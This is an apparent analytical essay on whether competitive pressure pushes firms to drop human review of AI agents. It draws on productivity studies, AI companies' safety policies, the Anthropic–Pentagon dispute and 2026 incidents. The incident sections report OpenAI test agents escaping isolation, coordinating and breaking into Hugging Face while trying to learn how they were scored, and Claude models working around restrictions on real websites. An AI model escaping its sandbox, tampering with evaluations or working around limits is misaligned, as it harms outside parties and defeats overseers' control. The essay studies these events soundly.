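A price war might do this, though less easily than one would expect. In the first case, an average task costs the fast firm 5 in damage and the careful firm only 3, of which 2 is for the check and 1 is for damage. If prices fell, the fast firm would lose money first.

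Fixed costs can reverse this. Suppose each firm must also pay 100 a day, however much it produces. The fast firm then breaks even at a price of 6 per task, but the careful firm loses 40 a day at that price because it spreads the cost over only 20 tasks. Careful firms are therefore most at risk in industries with high fixed costs, such as training advanced AI models, and less at risk where a firm can rent an agent and pay per task.

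The less restrained rival's advantage also has to last long enough to put the careful firm out of business, and the careful firm can usually copy its rival's methods before then. But copying them may mean giving up the restraint. If every careful firm dropped its checks after one bad year, human review would disappear without any company closing. The survival of restrained companies such as the Hudson's Bay Company is therefore only partial evidence against the selection argument, since that company survived partly by giving its traders more freedom.

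Copying can also reduce the pressure to loosen restraints. Gan considers an ideal case where every lab publishes its findings on AI capabilities at once. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a danger they all share, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In reality, labs publish late and keep some findings private. Copying protects restraint only if rivals can copy a new method before the leader uses it to win customers.

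Hendrycks replies to the objection that selection is slow by pointing out that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. People need decades to produce a new generation, while AI designs might go through many in minutes. This reply works well for AI designs but less well for companies, which gain and lose ground at a pace set by contracts, customers' habits and investors' patience. The two fur companies fought for decades and then merged before either had eliminated the other. Armstrong and colleagues regard encouraging groups to merge as the most useful way to reduce the number of competing teams. Regulators can also act in time, as the SEC did when it ended unchecked share orders for every broker at once.

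*Gradual Disempowerment* is less hopeful about regulation. Companies that grow rich by replacing people with AI can spend some of the money on influencing governments and public opinion, which would help them keep the rules loose. If so, the outcome depends partly on when a government acts. It will face much stronger opposition if it waits until the fast firms dominate an industry than if it acts while careful firms still have a large share.

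## How much does human review slow AI agents, and do firms gain by skipping it?

In the worked example, human review cut an AI agent's output from 100 tasks a day to 20. Figures from real programming teams imply smaller losses. Nearly all the evidence comes from software, where firms use agents most and their tools record almost everything people and agents do.

A person can check a coding agent at two points. The agent can ask for permission before each command or file change. When it finishes, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that another programmer can read before anyone merges it into the shared program. Many firms have dropped the first check and kept the second.

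### Approving each action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom people give Claude Code. According to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article that discusses the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Many people seem to stop approving steps in advance and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic warns that some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people changing a default setting to suit themselves. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

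The median turn, an unbroken stretch of work by the agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A programmer who is already at the keyboard loses little time by approving a command. Approval delays long tasks much more, because an agent that needs permission after two minutes may sit idle until somebody comes back.

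By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. For firms like the payroll company Gusto, the realistic alternative to an automatic check was often no check at all. Gusto adopted auto mode, which checks each action automatically, because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

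People review an agent's plans more closely than its individual actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and it is easier to judge whether the agent has misunderstood the task than whether one command among many is safe.

The 25% rise in pull requests among auto mode users is the closest thing to a measurement of how much approvals slow work. Taken at face value, it means teams without auto mode produce a fifth fewer pull requests. But Anthropic does not describe the comparison group, which may include people who had already turned the approval prompts off.

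The firms that Anthropic presents as examples have stopped supervising each step, but people still review the finished work and decide what goes into the product. A team at Adobe uses an agent in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers then review the pull requests. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has their pull requests ready for review by morning.

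### Reviewing finished code

Agents give reviewers more to read. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of engineering teams. It compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. Firms that adopted agents wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests.

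The teams did not finish significantly more work. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program, which they do once the code is in use. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, and Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become longer. Reviews took more time and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become a bottleneck.

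Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, describes a junior engineer interviewed for it. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the engineer's project, and that colleague could review the engineer's work about once a week. On a project like that, an agent that writes the code in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time.

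Pipeline Mag also offers a different explanation, which is that the agents' drafts may have been worse than people's. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request after agents arrived, although the pull requests were no larger. We would expect overload alone to make reviewers take longer over each change, but not to find more wrong with it. Stricter approval rules after outages could also account for some of the effect.

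A firm deciding whether to drop review needs to know which explanation is right. Dropping review ships good code sooner if that code is just waiting in a queue, but if reviewers are sending back bad drafts, it puts those drafts into the product, and somebody has to repair them later.

### What else holds up a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved changes), opened about 150% more pull requests and worked on 50% more projects. But they put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

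Review comes between the pull request and the release, so it could explain part of that drop, but not all of it. Autocomplete, which only suggests code as the programmer types, raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Most of that narrowing occurred between writing lines and committing them, before a reviewer would normally have seen the code. One release can also contain any number of changes, so a team that releases once a month may deliver much more without releasing more often.

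Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that work, which means that extra AI output is a very poor substitute for it. In a simplified version of their model with one stage, where code and human effort count equally, doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But human effort here includes deciding what to build, testing it and launching it, as well as review, so a firm that dropped review would still have to do the rest.

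Weak demand may limit the gains too. Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The data don't show whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because customers take time to find them. They also leave out software that companies buy or build for internal use.

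Google has sped up at least one large job while keeping human review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers review it. Agents and developers working together finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier.

### A company that let review thin out

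None of these studies covers a firm that stopped reading agent-written code altogether. The nearest case is an unnamed, medium-sized maker of business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

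The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, with most of the gain building up over months of use. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

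Total volume grew 3.1-fold because more developers were also contributing, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

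About half of all pull requests, both before and after, got a human approval without any comment. Some of the reviewers may have read the changes carefully, but the records can't show whether they did.

Careful reviews, in which a human wrote comments, became slower after AI use took off. Before then, the slowest tenth of pull requests reviewed this way took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more and more of them skipped this kind of review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than similar ones by the same author in the same month.

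These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by keeping its earlier rates of review. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests at the end as at the beginning, even though they covered a smaller share. If they could not have reviewed any more, keeping the old 89% coverage would have limited growth in pull requests to 2.4-fold instead of 3.1-fold, leaving the final volume about a quarter lower. Keeping written comments on the old 39% would have left it at only a little over half its actual level. Hiring more reviewers would have reduced either loss.

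If the careful firm in the worked example also lost only a quarter of its output, it would complete about 76 tasks a day instead of 20. Checking would then be more profitable once an error cost the firm about 460, instead of 875. Human review is therefore worth keeping for a much wider range of work when it slows the firm only modestly.

Reviewing less caused no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. In the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, the developers who submitted it made more fixes and added more features in the same part of the codebase, but fixes did not increase disproportionately. Reviewers also did not ask for more rounds of revision on AI-written changes, which is evidence that this company's agents did not produce bad drafts.

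These tests would miss a security hole that nobody found for a year, or code that gradually became harder to change. The company may also have put the AI label on safer changes. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which leaves open whether human reviewers would have caught the remaining errors.

Open-source projects give some idea of how common it is to do less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no signs of AI use, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

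Review was much rarer for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people directing many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. They already worked with less review than other contributors, and agents seem to have widened the gap.

### The missing evidence on profit

None of these studies connects less review with higher profit, a larger market share or a better chance of survival. He and colleagues had no financial results for the company they studied or records of which features its customers received. Chen and Stratton measured finished work and employment, Demirer and colleagues measured releases and app use, and Anthropic counted pull requests.

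The costs of agents are easier to see than the earnings. At the company that doubled its output, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Chen and Stratton found no change in overall employment after firms adopted agents, and their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Most of these firms therefore don't seem to have saved much on wages, nor were they finishing significantly more work. These data give little reason to think that agents had made the average firm more profitable by early 2026, let alone that skipping review had.

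Researchers can link technology to profit when they have the right records. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on data about AI in American manufacturing from 2017 and 2021. They found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run, especially at older businesses, with gains coming later. They studied the adoption of AI, not human review, but their results suggest that comparing firms after a single year could mislead, because a firm that has just reorganised around agents may have taken on the costs of the change before seeing the benefits.

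A study that settled whether firms gain by skipping review would have to combine data on reviews with data on business results. Jellyfish and similar companies have data on which code changes a person reviewed and how long it took. Tax or census records show revenue, profit and closures. The study would also have to find firms that reviewed less for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing, because a profitable firm can afford more reviewers and a failing one may lay them off.

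Random assignment would give the best evidence. A company that sells coding agents could choose at random which new business customers start with human review of every finished change and which start with automatic review, leaving each free to switch. Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 came close to such an experiment. It applied to Team plans from 14 August, while companies on Enterprise plans had to opt in for the time being. But firms on the two plans probably differ in size and caution, and the change affected approval of single actions, not review of finished code. Assigning teams at random within one firm would be easier and would show the effect on output and faults, but not on profit or survival, which depend on the whole firm.

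The study would also have to run for years and include many firms. If skipping review ruined one firm in 200 each year, a study that followed 100 firms that skipped it for one year would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. It would then record the gains from skipping review but not the risk. Researchers would also need to count harm to outsiders separately, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's systems, because a practice may harm others more than it benefits the firm.

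Finally, the study would have to test whether the faster firms took customers from the careful ones or only saved on wages, since savings alone would not drive the careful firms out of the market.

### When speed wins the customer

Until someone does such a study, the nature of the work is the best guide to whether firms would gain by skipping review. When a buyer takes the first acceptable offer, even a small delay loses the sale, as in the share trading that brokers once let through unchecked. A supplier whose agents answer requests for quotes could be in the same position if its buyers won't wait an hour for a person to approve the price.

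In other markets, customers pay mainly for reliability. A business that buys payroll software wants its staff paid correctly every month. It is unlikely to switch suppliers just because a rival released a feature two weeks sooner, but it might switch after one payroll error. Although Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting agents run freely, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business depends on.

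Neither consideration matters much for a lot of the work agents do. Nobody outside the firm is waiting for an internal tool, and Nuro loses nothing if a person reads its overnight agents' results the next morning. The speedup from AI also varies within a firm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. A firm whose main product is built on old code therefore loses less speed by reviewing changes to it.

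*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment that gives some direct evidence about profit. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The agent lost money in its first month, when it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. It did much better in a second trial at Anthropic's offices, with better models and oversight tools, including another AI agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

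These experiments involved trivial sums, and the second trial changed both the models and the oversight, so it can't show which change helped. But the shop didn't need to set prices within seconds. A person checking the discounts and orders once a day could have prevented many of the losses with almost no loss of sales.

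## What has happened when AI companies held back or did not?

Nobody has yet measured whether firms profit by skipping human review. But since 2025, AI companies have made several public decisions to loosen, keep or add a restraint, and each can serve as a small test of the argument. Some of these decisions concern the development of new models, where a company that delays loses time to a few close rivals. Others limit what AI agents may do once they are running, where a company loses particular jobs or customers. These limits are closer to human review. If a pause would ruin a developer, we can therefore infer little from that about whether an insurer can afford to have people check its agents' work. The cases are also few, and the companies' results depended on much besides their restraint.

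### Promises to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, in September 2023. Until 2026, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research group GovAI. The commitment did not depend on what rivals were doing.

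On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to safeguards. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets out the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason closely resembles the argument that restraint loses to a rival. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the policy argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

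Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the promise because of what it expected competition to do, before it had lost anything by keeping it. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the safeguards it did adopt in May 2025, stricter protections mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, were activated unilaterally and "at reasonable costs". Some rivals also followed its lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. If the argument is right, rivals should exploit a competitor's restraint rather than copy it. These companies did copy it, but the measures they copied were fairly inexpensive.

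Competition was only one of Anthropic's reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The federal government had become more interested in growth than in safety. Some protections that the old policy would eventually have required might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest standard of security against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible". A company that had promised to meet such a standard before continuing might have had to stop even without competitors.

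The new policy keeps some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
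| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments about competitors, but its table leaves out the hardest case, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic now promises to delay when it is far enough ahead or when everyone else is being careful, so the policy no longer tests whether a company can survive holding back alone. Most of what it still promises to do regardless of its rivals doesn't delay a release. These promises include publishing a report on its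 models' risks every three to six months and keeping central records of important development work, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble.

A company can also lose trust by giving up a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. If rivals also consider them worthless, Anthropic will find it harder to persuade them that it would slow down if they did the same.

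Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had made a similar allowance for competition when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", then announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change would not make severe harm appreciably more likely, and "still keep safeguards at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal obligations, where it calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

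The clause makes the same concession as Anthropic's revision, but OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released something dangerous, and it must announce that it is doing so. Outsiders could then see competition loosening a restraint as it happened. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, and a company that is losing customers has a reason to judge them harshly.

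### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude. The department was an important customer, with a $200 million contract, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but it still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

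Both prohibitions narrow what the AI may do. The one on fully autonomous weapons also in effect requires human review, because such weapons attack without a person deciding that they should. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for these weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon would have been the principal, and Anthropic, its supplier, was limiting what the AI could do for it. A customer has more reason to resent that than how a supplier runs its own agents.

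In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days after publishing its weaker pledge on pausing. It was evidently willing to lose a contract over what customers did with its models, even while dropping a promise about development that it had never had to act on.

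The government did much more than cancel the contract. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered companies working for the Pentagon, and those companies' partners, to stop all business with Anthropic. That could have cut Anthropic off from many private customers who had no interest in weapons.

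OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce this partly by running the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and staff involved. So a rival did step in where Anthropic had held back, but it described limits similar to Anthropic's. The two companies differed mainly over whether a supplier could prohibit a lawful use.

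### Two rulings on the same refusal

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to fight in two courts. It won an early order in San Francisco in March. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that the order left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, but reduced the fear that Anthropic would become "an industry pariah". On 27 August the same judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

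The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority considered the restrictions built into Claude as well as the terms of the contract. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the judges accepted that this could matter in combat. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

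This is a serious argument for loosening a restraint, and it does not depend on competition from a rival company. A commander has to plan for the possibility that a supplier's software will refuse an order in the middle of an operation, even if that rarely happens. The argument is stronger against restrictions inside the model than against a contract term, which both sides can read in advance. It is also weaker for surveillance, where a refusal would seldom endanger anyone's life.

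The military and its contractors currently may not use Claude in the department's systems, but the wider bans are blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

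### What the refusal cost

In March Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the San Francisco court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* also reports that he estimated the loss from Pentagon work alone at hundreds of millions. Most of the feared loss would therefore have come from other customers, who might have thought the government's order required them to leave.

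Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the harm was large, and the forecast assumed that the orders would stand. The March ruling suspended the broadest of them within about a month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges in Washington still accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case went on. In September the company still said that the designation had cost it billions.

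Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew to $16.95 billion for July to September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year before, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). At that rate, the $200 million contract was worth little more than one day's sales. Growth slowed that quarter and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but MarketWatch attributes the loss to the cost of computing power.

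These figures show that Anthropic kept its place in the market despite the refusal. It planned to list its shares before OpenAI, which had put off its own listing until 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). But the figures can't show that the refusal did little harm. Anthropic might have grown faster without it, though the refusal may also have attracted some customers who approved. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It also warns that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

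Anthropic had advantages that many firms lack. It sold a product that other customers badly wanted, the Pentagon accounted for little of its income, and a court stopped the government from scaring those customers away. A small defence contractor that refused the same demand might have closed before any judge heard its case. The greatest threat came from the government, a customer with the power to punish. Competition from OpenAI mattered much less, because a rival can take the work a company turns down but can't order that company's other customers to leave.

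### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence about the opposite mistake. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, later in July five agents built on the others' work to run commands on the company's research computers and change the evaluation's settings.

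OpenAI had relied on isolation, as Claude Code's sandbox does, and the isolation failed. It had not decided to let its agents attack other companies, so the case differs from that of a firm that drops human review to save time. But it bears on whether such a firm can depend on other safeguards. If nobody has to approve each step, nobody may be watching when the isolation fails. In OpenAI's case, people could not have read every step anyway, because over a thousand agents were at work.

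OpenAI then held back to some extent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that it paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. A few days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

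The release suggests that a leading company can pause some of its work without losing its position, but it is weak evidence about a full pause. OpenAI may have paused only work that had little to do with Astra, which was presumably nearly finished by July. The company might have released Astra sooner without the break-in, but outsiders would struggle to detect a delay of a few weeks.

OpenAI's rivals had similar incidents, so a customer who wanted to punish OpenAI by switching to another leading American developer would have had trouble finding one that had avoided the problem. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up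 had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour reckless, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September.

### Who pays for the damage?

The break-in first harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI's share of the harm was low at first.

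A lawsuit could raise that share. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation. If the state wins, the effect on other companies will depend on the penalty. A fine of a few million dollars would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, but an order to change how it tests agents could slow its work.

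The suit also came about four months after the break-in and more than two months after Astra went on sale. California stopped Cruise's driverless taxis within 22 days of the dragging accident by suspending their permits, but OpenAI needed no comparable federal permit to release a model. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful beforehand, but once something has gone wrong, a lawsuit works much more slowly than suspending a permit.

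Anthropic warns in its share filing that a catastrophe caused by AI may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Even compulsory insurance might not make a developer bear the full cost of harm on that scale.

Companies can also lose staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving rather than contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning about the danger but said the company was trying its best. One resignation does little damage to a large company, but AI developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety.

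Officials in Washington were meanwhile applying the argument to countries. On the day Coxon's departure became public, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was talking about stopping AI development, which means giving up far more than keeping a company's test agents off the internet does.

### Closing off the internet

Anthropic made that smaller sacrifice in October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

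One case from July shows why Anthropic could not simply rely on noticing mistakes and correcting them. A Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". A more serious act by an agent could have gone undetected or unreported for just as long.

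After the suspension, tests could continue at full speed only on tasks that don't need the live internet. The main drawback is probably that testing becomes less realistic. Customers use Claude on real websites, and a copy of the web made for testing will not contain everything an agent might encounter there. Anthropic could therefore miss faults that live testing would have found, leaving its customers to discover them.

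Anthropic's suspension gave competitors little advantage, however, because it stopped test agents from visiting websites and did not apply to the agents that customers use. OpenAI's partial pause was different because it affected work on new models, where the two companies compete. Both companies acted only after their agents had affected outsiders, so neither case shows a company giving up an advantage purely as a precaution.

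### Failing the task

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, addresses the behaviour that Anthropic found, in which an agent works around a restriction. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than get around the rules.

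Suppose a company asks an agent to update its customer records by evening, but the agent lacks permission to open one of the files. It might find a password elsewhere on the system and finish on time. Under Microsoft's rule, it would have to leave the job undone and report why. A person could then grant permission or decide that the file should stay closed.

This interrupts work much less than having a person approve every step, because the agent stops only when it reaches a limit. How much less depends on how well the company has set the limits. If they block one task in a thousand, few customers will notice, but if the permissions are out of date and block one in ten, employees will spend much of their day approving agents' requests. They may then start approving requests without checking them, or switch to a rival's agent that gets around the limits on its own.

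Some customers may also dislike the rule for the reason the appeals court gave in Anthropic's case. A model that stops when it meets a restriction is safer if the restriction is right, but can be dangerous if it stops halfway through something urgent. A hospital, for example, would want to know in advance what its agents will refuse to do and who can overrule them at night.

The rule also works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's models worked around restrictions, and training a model to prefer failure may be difficult when most of its training rewards success. When Microsoft published the draft code, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to revise the code and use it to guide development from 2027, so no results yet show whether customers will accept agents that fail more often.

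## Can review be made cheap enough to keep?

Under Microsoft's draft code, an agent takes up a person's time only when it reaches a limit. Firms have several other ways to make review cheaper. In the worked example, checking one task in ten is enough to make the careful firm more profitable than its unchecked rival, provided the firm knows which tasks to check and its reviewers catch most of the errors in them.

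### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest way to reduce the work of review is selective review, in which people check only the actions most likely to do serious harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes one form, "action gating", in which the agent needs explicit verification before it takes a consequential step. For example, an insurer's agent might sort claims and draft letters by itself but need approval before it rejects a claim.

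A firm can also let its agents take reversible actions and have a person review them afterwards. A programmer can undo a change to a test version of a program in seconds, for example, but nobody can unsend an email to ten thousand customers. As with a pull request, the person reviews finished work, so the agent does not wait, and the firm can choose to read only a sample.

Setting limits in advance replaces many small decisions with one large one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tightened its limits after agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests live, and reassessed how it designed them. It paused its riskiest cyber tests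 in the meantime and resumed most testing around the start of October. The delay was substantial, but it did not grow with each action the agents took afterwards.

Finally, an AI monitor can filter what people review. It examines what an agent does and, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), can trigger either an automatic safeguard or human review. Anthropic's auto mode uses an automatic safeguard.

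### Checking ten tasks in a hundred

In the worked example, an unchecked agent completes 100 tasks a day, each worth 10. If an error does 2,000 of harm, the agent does an average of 2,000 of harm a day. Suppose 10 of those tasks account for 90% of the expected harm, and people check only those 10.

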